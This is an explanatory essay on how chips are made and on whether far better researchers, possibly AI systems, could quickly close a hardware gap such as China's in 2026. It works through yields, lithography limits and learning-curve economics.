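# How Fast Superior Intelligence Could Close a Gap in Chip-Making

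## How advanced chips are made, and the question

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that carries billions of electrical switches (transistors) and the wiring between them. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a company or country that falls behind usually needs years to catch up. This difference in the chips two parties can make, called the hardware gap, matters outside the industry because phones, weapons and the largest artificial intelligence (AI) systems all run on advanced chips. Some people expect that much better researchers, human or artificial, would close a hardware gap quickly. Whether they are right depends on what making a chip involves.

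### One wafer through the factory

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon usually 300 millimetres across. Machines build the chips on it layer by layer, repeating roughly the same steps for each layer. Li describes these steps for general readers in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*. First, a machine deposits a thin film of material on the wafer. Another coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A lithography machine then shines light through a patterned plate, the reticle, to print the pattern into the resist. The fab washes away part of the resist and etches the pattern into the film underneath with gas or a chemical bath. For some layers, it also fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts. Then it strips off the remaining resist, cleans and flattens the surface, and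 starts the next layer.

An advanced wafer may go through the printing stage 80 times or more, according to *Semiconductor device manufacture*, an overview from IEEE, the engineers' professional body. Estimates of the total number of steps range from hundreds to thousands, and the whole process takes months. On the most critical layers, each new pattern must line up with the one below to within two nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Dust is a constant threat, so the air in a chip factory is kept about 10,000 times cleaner than the air outside, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*.

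Finally, the fab tests the wafer, a diamond saw cuts it into separate chips, and a packaging plant mounts each chip on a base that connects it to the rest of the device. Packaging used to be routine, but it is less so now because AI processors need high-bandwidth memory. This memory consists of several chips stacked and wired together vertically, and it sits in the same package as the processor so that data can reach the processor quickly. A country that wants to make AI chips therefore needs a memory fab and an advanced packaging line as well as a fab for processors.

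Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. It falls when particles or small errors spoil chips during manufacturing. Suppose a wafer has room for 60 large chips. If 42 work, the yield is 70%. If only 21 work, the yield is 35% and each good chip costs twice as much, because the fab spends the same amount on the wafer either way. Two fabs can therefore both be able to make a chip, but one can do it much more profitably.

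### Printing with light

Lithography sets how small the features on a chip can be. The limit follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML gives as:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the size of the smallest feature the machine can print, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics collect. The factor k1 covers everything else about the process and cannot physically fall below 0.25.

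Most lithography uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the better DUV machines use a wavelength of 193nm. In air the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1, so the smallest possible feature is about 48nm. In 2003 ASML, the Dutch company that dominates this market, developed immersion lithography, which raises the aperture limit by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* gives the resulting aperture as 1.35, which lowers the minimum feature size to about 36nm. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* lists one of the company's immersion machines at 38nm, so even very clever engineering could make the features from a single exposure only slightly smaller.

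Engineers can still print finer patterns with DUV through multiple patterning, which splits one pattern across several exposures, each filling in between the lines of the last. This requires extra rounds of depositing and etching, and each round adds a chance of misalignment. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, reports that the method can reach towards 5nm-class chips, but with larger chips, lower yields and longer manufacturing times.

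The other route is a shorter wavelength. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5nm, prints features of 13nm in one exposure, and the newest machines reach 8nm, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. On a 7nm-class chip, one EUV exposure can replace three or four DUV cycles, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine*. The light is very hard to produce and handle. Lasers hit droplets of molten tin 60,000 times a second, turning each one into a plasma that emits EUV. Almost every material absorbs this light, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors in a vacuum. ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years developing the technology and is still the only company that sells such machines. Export restrictions keep the machines out of China.

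### What a "7nm" chip is

Chipmakers call each generation of their technology a process node and label it in nanometres, such as 7nm, 5nm or 2nm. The numbers were once related to the size of a part on the chip, but they have matched no physical dimension since about the 28nm and 22nm generations, as All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* points out. Firms also use the numbers inconsistently, so Intel's 10nm is roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7nm.

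Gate pitch, the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates, and metal pitch, the spacing between neighbouring wires, are more useful. Multiplied together, they give a fair estimate of the smallest area a transistor can take up, an engineer at the chip designer Arm explains in *The Node Is Nonsense*, an article in *IEEE Spectrum*. But one pitch alone can mislead. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC's N+3 process, which it counts as 7nm-class, has a tightest metal pitch of 32.5nm. That is finer than the metal pitch of Intel's much newer 18A process, yet N+3 packs transistors 38% less densely, according to James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*. If lines and gaps are equally wide, a 32.5nm pitch means lines about 16nm wide. That is less than half the width one immersion exposure can print, so SMIC, which has no EUV machines, must be using multiple patterning for those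 lines.

### Who designs, who makes, who builds the tools

Few companies do all of this themselves. Wong and Plummer, in *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, divide the work into four stages: designing the chip, developing the production process, fabrication, and test and assembly. They compare the chip design to a recipe and fabrication to the cooking. Process development is then like planning the restaurant, its menu and its kitchen. They write that policy debates often overlook process development, although it is expensive and slow to learn, and firms sustain it through tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how. This stage probably matters most for catching up.

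Firms divide the work along similar lines. "Fabless" companies such as Nvidia only design chips. Foundries make chips that other companies have designed. Integrated manufacturers do both, and separate toolmakers supply the machines. A new leading-edge fab costs around $20 billion (Bown and Wang 2024, *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*), which largely explains why so many firms prefer to design chips and have others make them.

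Seven companies come up again and again:

- TSMC, in Taiwan, opened in 1987 as the first company to make chips purely on contract. It took a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).
- Samsung, in South Korea, is a foundry and also one of the largest makers of memory chips.
- Intel, in the United States, designs and makes its own processors and led the industry for many years.
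- SMIC is China's leading foundry. Its share of the world market was 5.4% in the same quarter, just behind Samsung's 5.9%, in the ranking that Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reports.
- Huawei, also Chinese, designs chips, and SMIC makes them. The Kirin 9030 Pro phone processor was the most advanced chip made in China when it came out in late 2025, according to Lee (2026), in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*.
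- CXMT, which started in the Chinese city of Hefei in 2016, is the country's main maker of DRAM, the working memory of a computer and the kind of chip that goes into high-bandwidth memory.
- ASML builds lithography machines, both DUV and EUV.

### The question

Suppose a country's best fab now makes the chips that the leader's fab made five years ago. It prints them with DUV and has lower yields and fewer machines than the leader's fab. The country then gains researchers far better than the leader's. These might be brilliant people who have moved there, or AI systems that reason about physics and process engineering better and faster than anyone on the leader's staff. They have never run a production line and have none of the leader's records. The country's machines, buildings and suppliers are at first unchanged.

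How many years sooner does that country catch up than it would have with its old staff? "Superior intelligence" here means only research ability well above the rival's, without any production experience. The claim that it closes the gap quickly depends on four premises.

1. The gap is mostly missing knowledge.
2. Researchers can work that knowledge out by thinking, without having to produce chips to learn it.
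3. The physical work left over is short.
4. The leader does not pull away in the meantime.

A quick catch-up needs all four. If one of them is only half true, the new researchers still save time, but less of it.

Everyone agrees that a lagging firm lacks knowledge, but premise 1 is disputed because people disagree about how much else it lacks. If two firms own the same machines and spend about the same, and one still trails, the likely difference is knowledge. A firm that jumps forward after hiring a rival's engineers is also evidence for the premise, while a firm that knows exactly what to do but is still waiting for machines or buildings is evidence against it. Real cases can be hard to classify. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) argues that China's many AI chip designers are constrained by SMIC's limited 7nm-class capacity before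 they reach the limits of their own design skill. That shortage could come from too few machines or from too many failed chips, which would largely reflect a lack of know-how.

A defender of premise 1 can reply that a machine is knowledge too, since somebody had to work out how to build it. This is partly right, but a country that had worked out the whole design of an EUV machine would still need firms able to make the parts. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, the company buys about 80% of its materials and parts from a worldwide network of suppliers.

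Tacit knowledge matters for Premise 2. Fabs that reach good yields on their first wafers because simulation had already found the problems would support the premise, as would research spending that cuts costs with no extra output. Costs that keep falling as a firm makes more chips, whatever it spends on research, would count against it, as would faults that appear only when a fab processes real wafers in large numbers. ASML's work shows both kinds of learning. The company says that neural networks could cut one simulation of a part in the EUV light source from 24 hours to seconds, so that its engineers can try many more designs on a computer. Yet the light source took from 2010 to 2018 to go from one watt to the 250 watts that volume production needed, with steps at 10, 50 and 100. Some of that gain came from ideas, such as flattening the tin droplet before the main laser pulse hits it. ASML's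 account doesn't make clear whether a much better physicist would have had that idea in 2010 or whether it took years of watching real droplets. Much of the argument over superior intelligence depends on cases like this.

Even a researcher who knew everything would have to wait for wafers to pass through the fab, for buildings to go up, and for machines to be installed and tested. Premise 3 holds if these minimum physical times are short, or if a well-run project can overlap them. It would be supported by evidence that fabs went up much faster once money and planning improved, or that past delays came mostly from indecision. Long chains of trials that each depend on the previous result would count against it, because faster thinking shortens only the pauses between trials.

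Premise 4 concerns the leader. The follower benefits if the leader stumbles or slows down as the physics gets harder, and is worse off if the leader keeps bringing out new nodes or gets the same AI systems. TSMC is still advancing. Its 2nm process earned its first revenue in the second quarter of 2026, as 蘇 (2026) reported in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Total revenue that quarter was about $40 billion, and the company's forecast for the fourth quarter is $52.3–54.3 billion, according to DIGITIMES's *台積電3Q26法說* (2026). Revenue is a loose guide to technical progress because prices have also been rising, but it pays for the next generation of fabs.

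How long the follower takes to catch up depends heavily on the leader's pace. Suppose the new researchers let the follower cover two years' worth of the leader's progress in every calendar year. A five-year gap then closes in two and a half years if the leader has stopped, and in five years if the leader keeps moving at its old speed.

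## What a hardware gap consists of, and how large China's is in 2026

The four premises are easier to judge against a real case. China is the best one available, because export controls have kept the best tools out of its large chip industry and outside analysts have taken its chips apart and estimated its output. How far behind it is depends on the measure. Five are useful:

- years behind: the time since the leader first produced an equivalent chip
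- cost per working chip, which depends on the cost of a wafer and on yield
- home-made tools: how much of the machinery and design software a country can build for itself
- yearly output: the number of AI chips a country makes in a year, multiplied by the performance of each
- installed stock: the AI computing power its companies already own, whoever made the chips

For China in 2026 the answers run from three years behind to a 200-fold shortfall in output.

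### Years behind

Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor is the best evidence of how far SMIC has come. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined slices of one under an electron microscope. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, compare it with a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on N6, a refined version of its 7nm process. SMIC makes the Kirin 9030 on its N+3 process, which fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 107.7 million for N6. The cells that engineers build circuits from are 9.5% smaller in each direction than on N+2, SMIC's previous process, so about 22% more transistors fit in the same area.

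TSMC uses EUV for N6. SMIC uses multiple patterning instead, and halves the spacing of the finest wires twice, where TSMC needs to do so only once. SMIC also saves space through layout, for example by putting each transistor's electrical contact directly above the working part instead of to one side. Even so, Ahmad and Wagner judge that SMIC's N+3 does not match N6 on cost or maturity.

The chip lags further on power. Huawei's fastest processor core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer arithmetic on 1 watt, making it more than five times as energy-efficient. Apple's chips are made on much newer TSMC processes, but that explains only part of the difference, because core design also matters. Per clock cycle, Huawei's fastest core performs roughly like an Arm design from 2021. Its middle and smallest cores do 17% and 14% more integer work per cycle than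 their predecessors, which Ahmad and Wagner attribute to better design.

The number of years therefore depends on what one compares. Lee reports SemiAnalysis's view that the processor, when it came out, performed like the one in a three-year-old flagship Android phone. The gap is longer when measured by density. SMIC was at least five years behind TSMC, because Huawei's 2025 processor is less dense than the 5nm chips Huawei was buying from TSMC before export controls cut off the supply in late 2020. TechInsights, a rival teardown firm, similarly found in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* that N+3 is denser than N+2 but well short of commercial 5nm processes.

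Huawei's AI chips, the Ascend series, trail Nvidia's by about four years. The research group Epoch AI compares the newest, the Ascend 950, with Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022 and is used by analysts as a common unit of AI computing power. The Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic as the H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

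CXMT's ordinary memory, which is in some versions of the Kirin phone, is in a similar position. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that it is about as dense as the generation other makers call 1z. Samsung has shipped the next generation, 1a, in volume since 2022, so CXMT was at least three years behind when it packaged the phone's chips in late 2025.

### Cost per working chip

CXMT is much weaker in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E chips work, against about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, according to two people quoted by Reuters in October (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). If a wafer costs both firms the same, each good chip costs CXMT between 2.3 and 3.5 times as much. In tests, CXMT's chips also performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT still planned to start limited production by the end of the year, because Chinese AI chip designers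 cannot get enough memory. CXMT has 10% of the world's DRAM revenue, so its trouble is with HBM rather than with running a memory fab.

SMIC does not publish its yield on N+3, but Huawei's design choices give a hint. Bigger chips catch more defects, and in the simplest model yield falls exponentially with area:

Y = e^(−D × A)

Y is the yield, A is the area of the chip, and D is the average number of defects per unit area. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect density, only 12% of chips measuring 800 square millimetres would. Huawei built its 2025 AI chip, the Ascend 910C, from two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and its 2026 chip from two of about 400. On Epoch AI's assumption, the smaller pieces raise the yield from about 18% to 35%, so each wafer gives twice as much working silicon, but each chip has less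 room for computing. TSMC reportedly made many of the older pieces, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the design because it now relies much more on SMIC.

The difference is smaller at the prices buyers pay. Nvidia's B300 sells for roughly $40,000, and Epoch AI assumes $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's chip with HBM. At those prices, the Nvidia chip does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and the two chips have the same memory bandwidth per dollar. But prices can reflect subsidies or thin margins, so they are a poor guide to what SMIC and CXMT spend.

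### Home-made tools

China's position in chipmaking tools varies too much from step to step for a single number to describe it. The country has reportedly begun mass-producing immersion DUV lithography machines, but Epoch AI doubts that it will build more advanced ones before 2030.

Design software is the opposite case. Engineers lay out modern chips with specialised programs, and the American firms Synopsys and Cadence are leading suppliers. Huawei cannot buy from them because it is on a US trade blacklist, but it has shipped several generations of phone processors using software that it, SMIC and Chinese universities wrote. However, Ahmad and Wagner found only one library of standard cells in the Kirin 9030, whereas TSMC offers designers a dense one and a fast one. They suspect that limited design software is part of the reason.

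Tools for stacking chips fall in between. Epoch AI finds that US controls do not cover most of this equipment, including the machines that align and bond wafers, but do cover the machines that fill the vertical connections between layers with metal. So China can buy much of what it needs, but that doesn't mean it can make these tools itself. Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market in one kind of bonder, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own bonder in March 2026.

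### Yearly output of AI chips

A widely quoted comparison puts Huawei's output of AI computing power at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2.2% in 2027. It comes from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) repeats the figures. According to The Wire China, McGuire based the 5.3% on the assumption that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2025.

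McGuire meant that as a high case. He doubled the highest public estimate of Huawei's production to show that the company would still be far behind. His median case has Huawei below 3% of Nvidia's output, falling to 1% by 2027. He also helped design the US chip controls and argues for keeping them, so readers may want to compare his figures with an estimate from the other side. Nvidia, which was lobbying to sell in China, told the US government that Huawei would sell 1 million AI chips in 2025, while the US commerce secretary put China's capacity at 200,000. If 800,000 chips come to 5.3%, Nvidia's estimate of 1 million would come to less than 7%.

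Epoch AI's newer estimate partly supports the high case. It now thinks Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, Huawei's 2026 output would equal 880,000 H100s against Nvidia's 23 million, or just under 4%. The top of Epoch AI's range is 6%.

Counting chips alone gives a very different impression, because a weak chip counts as much as a strong one. Chinese firms delivered 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, or 41%, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*.

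It is also unclear how much of Huawei's output counts as Chinese. In Epoch AI's breakdown for 2026, about 430,000 of the 1.5 million chips use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers supplied in 2025, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese firms can make, which limits the work those chips do well. The remaining 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would out-produce it nearly 200-fold in 2026 and about 100-fold in 2028.

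Even the figure of 240,000 may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, wrote in late November that no Chinese maker was making HBM in volume yet. CXMT's HBM3E is in trial production and might reach mass production in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

Processor wafers look less scarce, at least for Huawei. SemiAnalysis forecasts that SMIC will have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below in 2026, and estimates that 20,000 of those would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies every month. China's smaller chip designers may still struggle to get a share of the remaining capacity.

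### Installed stock

A country can own more computing power than it makes. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, equivalent to roughly a million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Their share has been falling. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median brings China's share to about 8%.

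China's official count of its AI computing power was 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, about what one H100 does in 16-bit arithmetic. If the official count also uses 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to Epoch AI's total with smuggled chips included.

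Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reports that the Chinese academician Wu Hequan put China's share of global computing capacity at 21%, against 46% for the United States. Wu may have been counting ordinary computing as well as AI chips, which would make the share a poor guide to the AI gap.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead estimates the total from how much AI people in China use. The result depends heavily on what fraction of the country's chips are running at any moment. The central guess is 20%, and each percentage point of difference changes the total by about 186,000 H100s.

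Chinese firms also rent computing power abroad, which gives them access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relays a report in the *South China Morning Post*. That is about as much as they legally owned at the end of 2025. Rented machines count towards what China can use today, but a foreign government could cut off access to them.

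It also matters how concentrated the chips are, since training a large model works best with all of them in one place. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### How much of the gap is missing knowledge

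Premise 1 is that a hardware gap consists mostly of missing knowledge. The table sorts China's gap by what is mainly missing and by what better researchers could supply without waiting for anything else.

| Part of the gap | Mainly missing | What better research could supply directly |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design, and the software that runs AI models on the chips | Knowledge | Most of it |
| Design software | A tool that is almost entirely knowledge | Most of it |
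| Yield at SMIC and CXMT | Knowledge, some of it from production | Some of it, but it is unclear how much |
| Transistor density | Tools, above all EUV | Layouts and stacking that partly make up for the missing machines |
| HBM wafers | Factories and tools | Little |
| Installed stock | Accumulated chips | Nothing |

The software row shows that knowledge can matter a lot even when the hardware exists. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. Its researchers also found that the Ascend 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's performance, though on paper it has about 80% of the processing power. Better software might recover much of that loss, but that would raise output by only about a third.

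Density is more contested, because engineering can make up for a missing machine. Huawei lacks EUV, so it stacks two layers of circuits, and it reports 54% more transistors per unit of footprint for its first stacked phone chip, in 2026. However, each stack uses two pieces of silicon, so the higher density does not mean more chips from each wafer. Stacking also works much less well for large chips. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, two 800-square-millimetre pieces would both work only about 1% of the time. Huawei does not plan a stacked AI chip until 2030.

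Epoch AI's estimate of the 200-fold output gap gives a rough idea of how much knowledge alone could do. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power, which multiply to about 200. If superior researchers raised CXMT's HBM yield from 25% to SK Hynix's 70% overnight, its HBM output would rise to 2.8 times its current level. If they also matched Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte, Nvidia would still make about 26 times as much. The second assumption is generous, since part of Nvidia's advantage comes from EUV. The calculation is approximate because the yields come from Reuters' sources and Epoch AI's model uses its own.

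The remaining gap is mostly a shortage of wafers. A defender of premise 1 could answer that the low yield partly causes this shortage. CXMT puts only about 9% of its DRAM wafers into HBM, and it would have good reason to put in more if most of the chips worked. Raising that share to 30%, which Epoch AI thinks possible by 2030, would shrink the 26-fold gap to about eightfold. But CXMT would first have to install the extra equipment, some of which US controls cover, and give up sales of ordinary memory.

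For China in 2026, premise 1 is only partly true. It is strongest for software, design and yield, and weakest for the number of wafers and the installed stock, where the shortfalls are largest. This balance may shift as China's memory fabs grow. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM will shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte will grow from 2.7-fold to nine-fold. TSMC's denser processes would account for roughly a factor of two of that nine. Most of the rest would come from packaging, chip design and the amount of memory each firm attaches, which better researchers could work on. They would get the chance only if CXMT had built its new production lines by then.

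## The learning curve: what production experience is worth

Chipmakers get better at making a chip as they make more of it, so SMIC and CXMT probably have lower yields partly because they have had less practice. Premise 2 is that researchers can work out missing knowledge without producing chips. To judge it, we need to know how much practice helps and whether a better research team could get the same benefit without it. Economists have estimated the benefit of practice in chipmaking since the 1970s. They agree fairly well on how large it is, but much less on what causes it.

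### How a fab improves its yield

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as many as 90% of chips can fail when a firm starts making a new memory chip, and that with practice the failures can drop below 10%. Some chips fail because of stray particles, and others because a step drifts outside its physical limits, for example when an etch goes slightly too deep. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) says this drift causes more trouble in new processes because engineers do not yet understand the limits well.

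The yield formula from the previous section, Y = e^(−D × A), shows how much removing defects raises yield. It assumes that defects land at random and that any one of them ruins a chip, so yield is the chance that a chip has no defects. The table applies the formula to a phone chip of 1 cm² and an AI chip of 8 cm².

| | 0.5 defects per cm² | 0.1 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 1 cm² | 61% | 90% |
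| AI chip, 8 cm² | 2% | 45% |

Cutting the defect density from 0.5 to 0.1 yields about 50% more good phone chips from each wafer. For the AI chip, the yield rises from just under 2% to 45%, which gives about 25 times as many good chips. Practice therefore helps a country that wants large AI chips far more than one that wants phone chips. The formula somewhat underestimates the yield of large chips, because real defects tend to cluster and because chipmakers can sell a large chip with a few faulty parts switched off.

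A wafer costs the same to process however many of its chips work, so losing 20% of them raises the cost of each good chip by 25%, as Appleyard and colleagues point out. Raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts that cost to a ninth. Yield accounted for roughly 80% of the cost of a 64K DRAM in 1982, according to an OECD estimate that Irwin and Klenow cite.

Finding the causes of defects takes a lot of comparison. Irwin and Klenow quote IBM engineers who described in 1982 how the company's plants in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Burlington, Vermont, regularly reviewed what was spoiling a memory chip they both made. When one plant found a fix, the other quickly copied it, and yields rose at both. This required good analysis, but also two factories making the same chip and failing in slightly different ways.

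Firms differ greatly in their starting yields. Appleyard and colleagues simulated the cost of poor yield for eight processes for making 4-megabit DRAMs, using actual yields and assuming that every wafer cost $1,000. A chip cost about $15 before counting failures. Poor yield cost one early producer almost $14 more per good chip than it cost the best firm, and one very bad start added more than $1,400. The costs converged over time but still differed after three years. Across the wider sample, fabs that started with many defects found it very hard to catch up with fabs that started with few, especially on the smallest features.

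### The formula for learning

Economists usually write the relation between experience and cost as:

c = c0 × H^γ

Here c is the cost of making one more chip, H is experience, usually measured by cumulative output, and c0 is the cost when H equals 1. The exponent γ (gamma) is negative, so cost falls as experience grows. Doubling H multiplies the cost by 2^γ, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^γ. If γ is −0.322, then 2^γ is 0.80 and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

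A fab with steady monthly production doubles its cumulative output quickly at first and then more slowly, by the end of months 2, 4, 8 and 16. At a 20% learning rate, its unit cost after 16 months is 41% of what it was after one. The next 20% cut takes another 16 months unless the fab expands. If yield accounted for all the savings, a rise from 10% to 90% would take almost ten doublings, or about 900 times the initial cumulative output.

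Better researchers could lower c0 by designing a process that works better from the first wafer, or they could learn more from each wafer, which has the same effect as a larger H. In its strongest form, Premise 2 requires nearly all the improvement to come from a lower c0, because experience otherwise comes only from running wafers.

### What economists have measured

Irwin and Klenow had quarterly shipments from 32 firms, covering seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. They did not have the firms' costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares, on the assumption that firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Their main findings were:

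- The learning rate averaged 20%. Depending on the generation and the method, it ranged from 10% to 29%.
- A firm learned over three times as much from making a chip itself as from another firm making one.
- Spillovers were about as strong between countries as within them.
- Japanese firms learned no faster than others, although many people at the time believed they did.

To measure spillovers, the study defined a firm's experience as its own output plus a fraction of every other firm's. That fraction was about 0.3 for both domestic and foreign rivals. Because the rest of the world usually made more than three times as much as any one firm, a typical firm gained more in total from its rivals' output than from its own. The data could not show how the knowledge spread, but it may have been through engineers changing employers, joint ventures or informal contacts.

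They also tested whether practice with one generation of memory chips helped with the next. Practice made a real difference in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1M chips. Consistent with this, when the market moved from 16K to 64K chips, seven firms without earlier production experience entered successfully and five firms left.

Memory chips from the 1970s and 1980s may be a poor guide to modern logic chips, which vary much more between customers. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) studies foundries instead. It uses 17,089 survey responses in which fabless firms reported the prices and quantities of the wafers they bought between 2004 and 2019. The survey records only the foundry's country, so the model treats each country as a single firm. Taiwan is mostly TSMC, and China is mostly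 SMIC.

Their estimate of γ is −0.364, which gives a learning rate of 22.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4% to 27.9%. In their measure of experience, a chip that a firm makes on a different node counts as 0.18 of a chip it makes on the same node, and a chip that a foreign foundry makes on the same node counts as 0.14. So a foundry learns about seven times as much from each chip it makes as from each chip a foreign rival makes on the same node.

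These results depend heavily on the spillovers. If the model counts only a foundry's own output on a node, the learning rate is just 4.5%. Counting its other nodes raises the figure to 12.4%, and adding foreign output brings it to 22.3%. The estimates differ because prices followed different paths in different countries. Taiwan and Japan were early to produce 90nm chips, and their prices began high and fell fast. China came later, started at a much lower price, and then cut it only slowly. Goldberg and colleagues read the low starting price as a sign that China had already benefited from the leaders' experience. On that reading, China's prices alone would understate how much its foundries had learned.

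The low starting price could also reflect heavier Chinese subsidies in the first years of production. Goldberg and colleagues' model allows for differences in wages and for subsidies that stay constant over the years, but they cannot rule out this explanation. They point out that latecomers from other countries also entered below the leaders' prices on another group of nodes, so a Chinese policy alone would not explain the pattern.

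The data may also understate learning because customers pay by the wafer and share the risk of low yield with the foundry. One contract with TSMC, for example, guaranteed a yield of at least 65% on the first 300 wafers. When yield rises above the guaranteed level, the customer gets more working chips for the same price, so wafer prices do not reflect the improvement.

The evidence is more divided on whether practice carries over from one generation to the next. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied EPROMs, a type of memory chip that keeps its contents without power. He found, as Irwin and Klenow did, that firms learn mostly from their own output and that domestic and foreign rivals matter about equally. But he found carry-over between generations throughout, which they did not, and he suggests that it could explain why Intel led the EPROM market for so long. Cabral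 and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*, found that firms with experience of the generation just before a new process were more likely to adopt it, but found no such effect for experience with older technologies.

If practice carries over for only one generation, much of the leader's long history is of little use on its newest node, which is mostly good news for a follower. But skipping a node is risky, because the follower would lack the experience most likely to help. SMIC's production on its 7nm-class process would help somewhat on a 5nm one, though probably much less than the same amount of 5nm production.

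### A worked example

Suppose the world has made 100 units of some chip. The leader made 60, a follower made 1, and other firms made the remaining 39. All the firms have the same c0, and each doubling of experience cuts cost by 20%.

If firms learn only from their own output, the leader has 60 times the follower's experience, and its unit cost is 60^(−0.322), or about 27%, of the follower's. If another firm's output instead counts one third as much as a firm's own, roughly as Irwin and Klenow found, the leader's experience becomes 60 + 40/3, or 73.3, and the follower's becomes 1 + 99/3, or 34. The ratio shrinks from 60 to about 2.2, and the leader's cost rises to about 78% of the follower's. The last row of the table uses the learning rate and the foreign spillover from Goldberg and colleagues and leaves out experience on other nodes.

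| Assumption | Leader's experience | Follower's experience | Leader's unit cost as a share of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spillovers, 20% learning rate | 60 | 1 | 27% |
| Others' output counts one third, 20% learning rate | 73.3 | 34 | 78% |
| Others' output counts 0.14, 22.3% learning rate | 65.6 | 14.9 | 58% |

A follower that has made one sixtieth as much as the leader could therefore have a cost per chip 1.3 to 3.7 times the leader's, depending mostly on the spillovers. A follower cut off from the leader's suppliers and customers would be nearer the first row.

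CXMT's high-bandwidth memory gives a rough check. Given the yields in the previous section, and assuming the two companies' wafers cost the same, a good chip costs SK Hynix 29% to 43% of what it costs CXMT. That range is closer to the first row than to the other two. But CXMT also has restricted access to tools, so inexperience may not explain the whole difference.

To match the leader's cost at once, the follower's researchers would have to cut c0 by 73%, 22% or 42%, depending on the row of the table. The follower could instead gain experience by producing. With spillovers at one third, it would have to make about 39 more units, or 39 times its output so far, to reach the leader's present experience if every other firm stopped production.

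Leaders also have a reason to sell cheaply while a node is new, because every order adds to their experience. Goldberg and colleagues calculate that Taiwan's wafers would typically have cost 9% more if its foundries had ignored the future savings from learning. Their model assumes that foundries take these savings into account, so the 9% is weak evidence that they do. If they do, a follower with high early costs will find it harder to win the orders it needs to gain experience.

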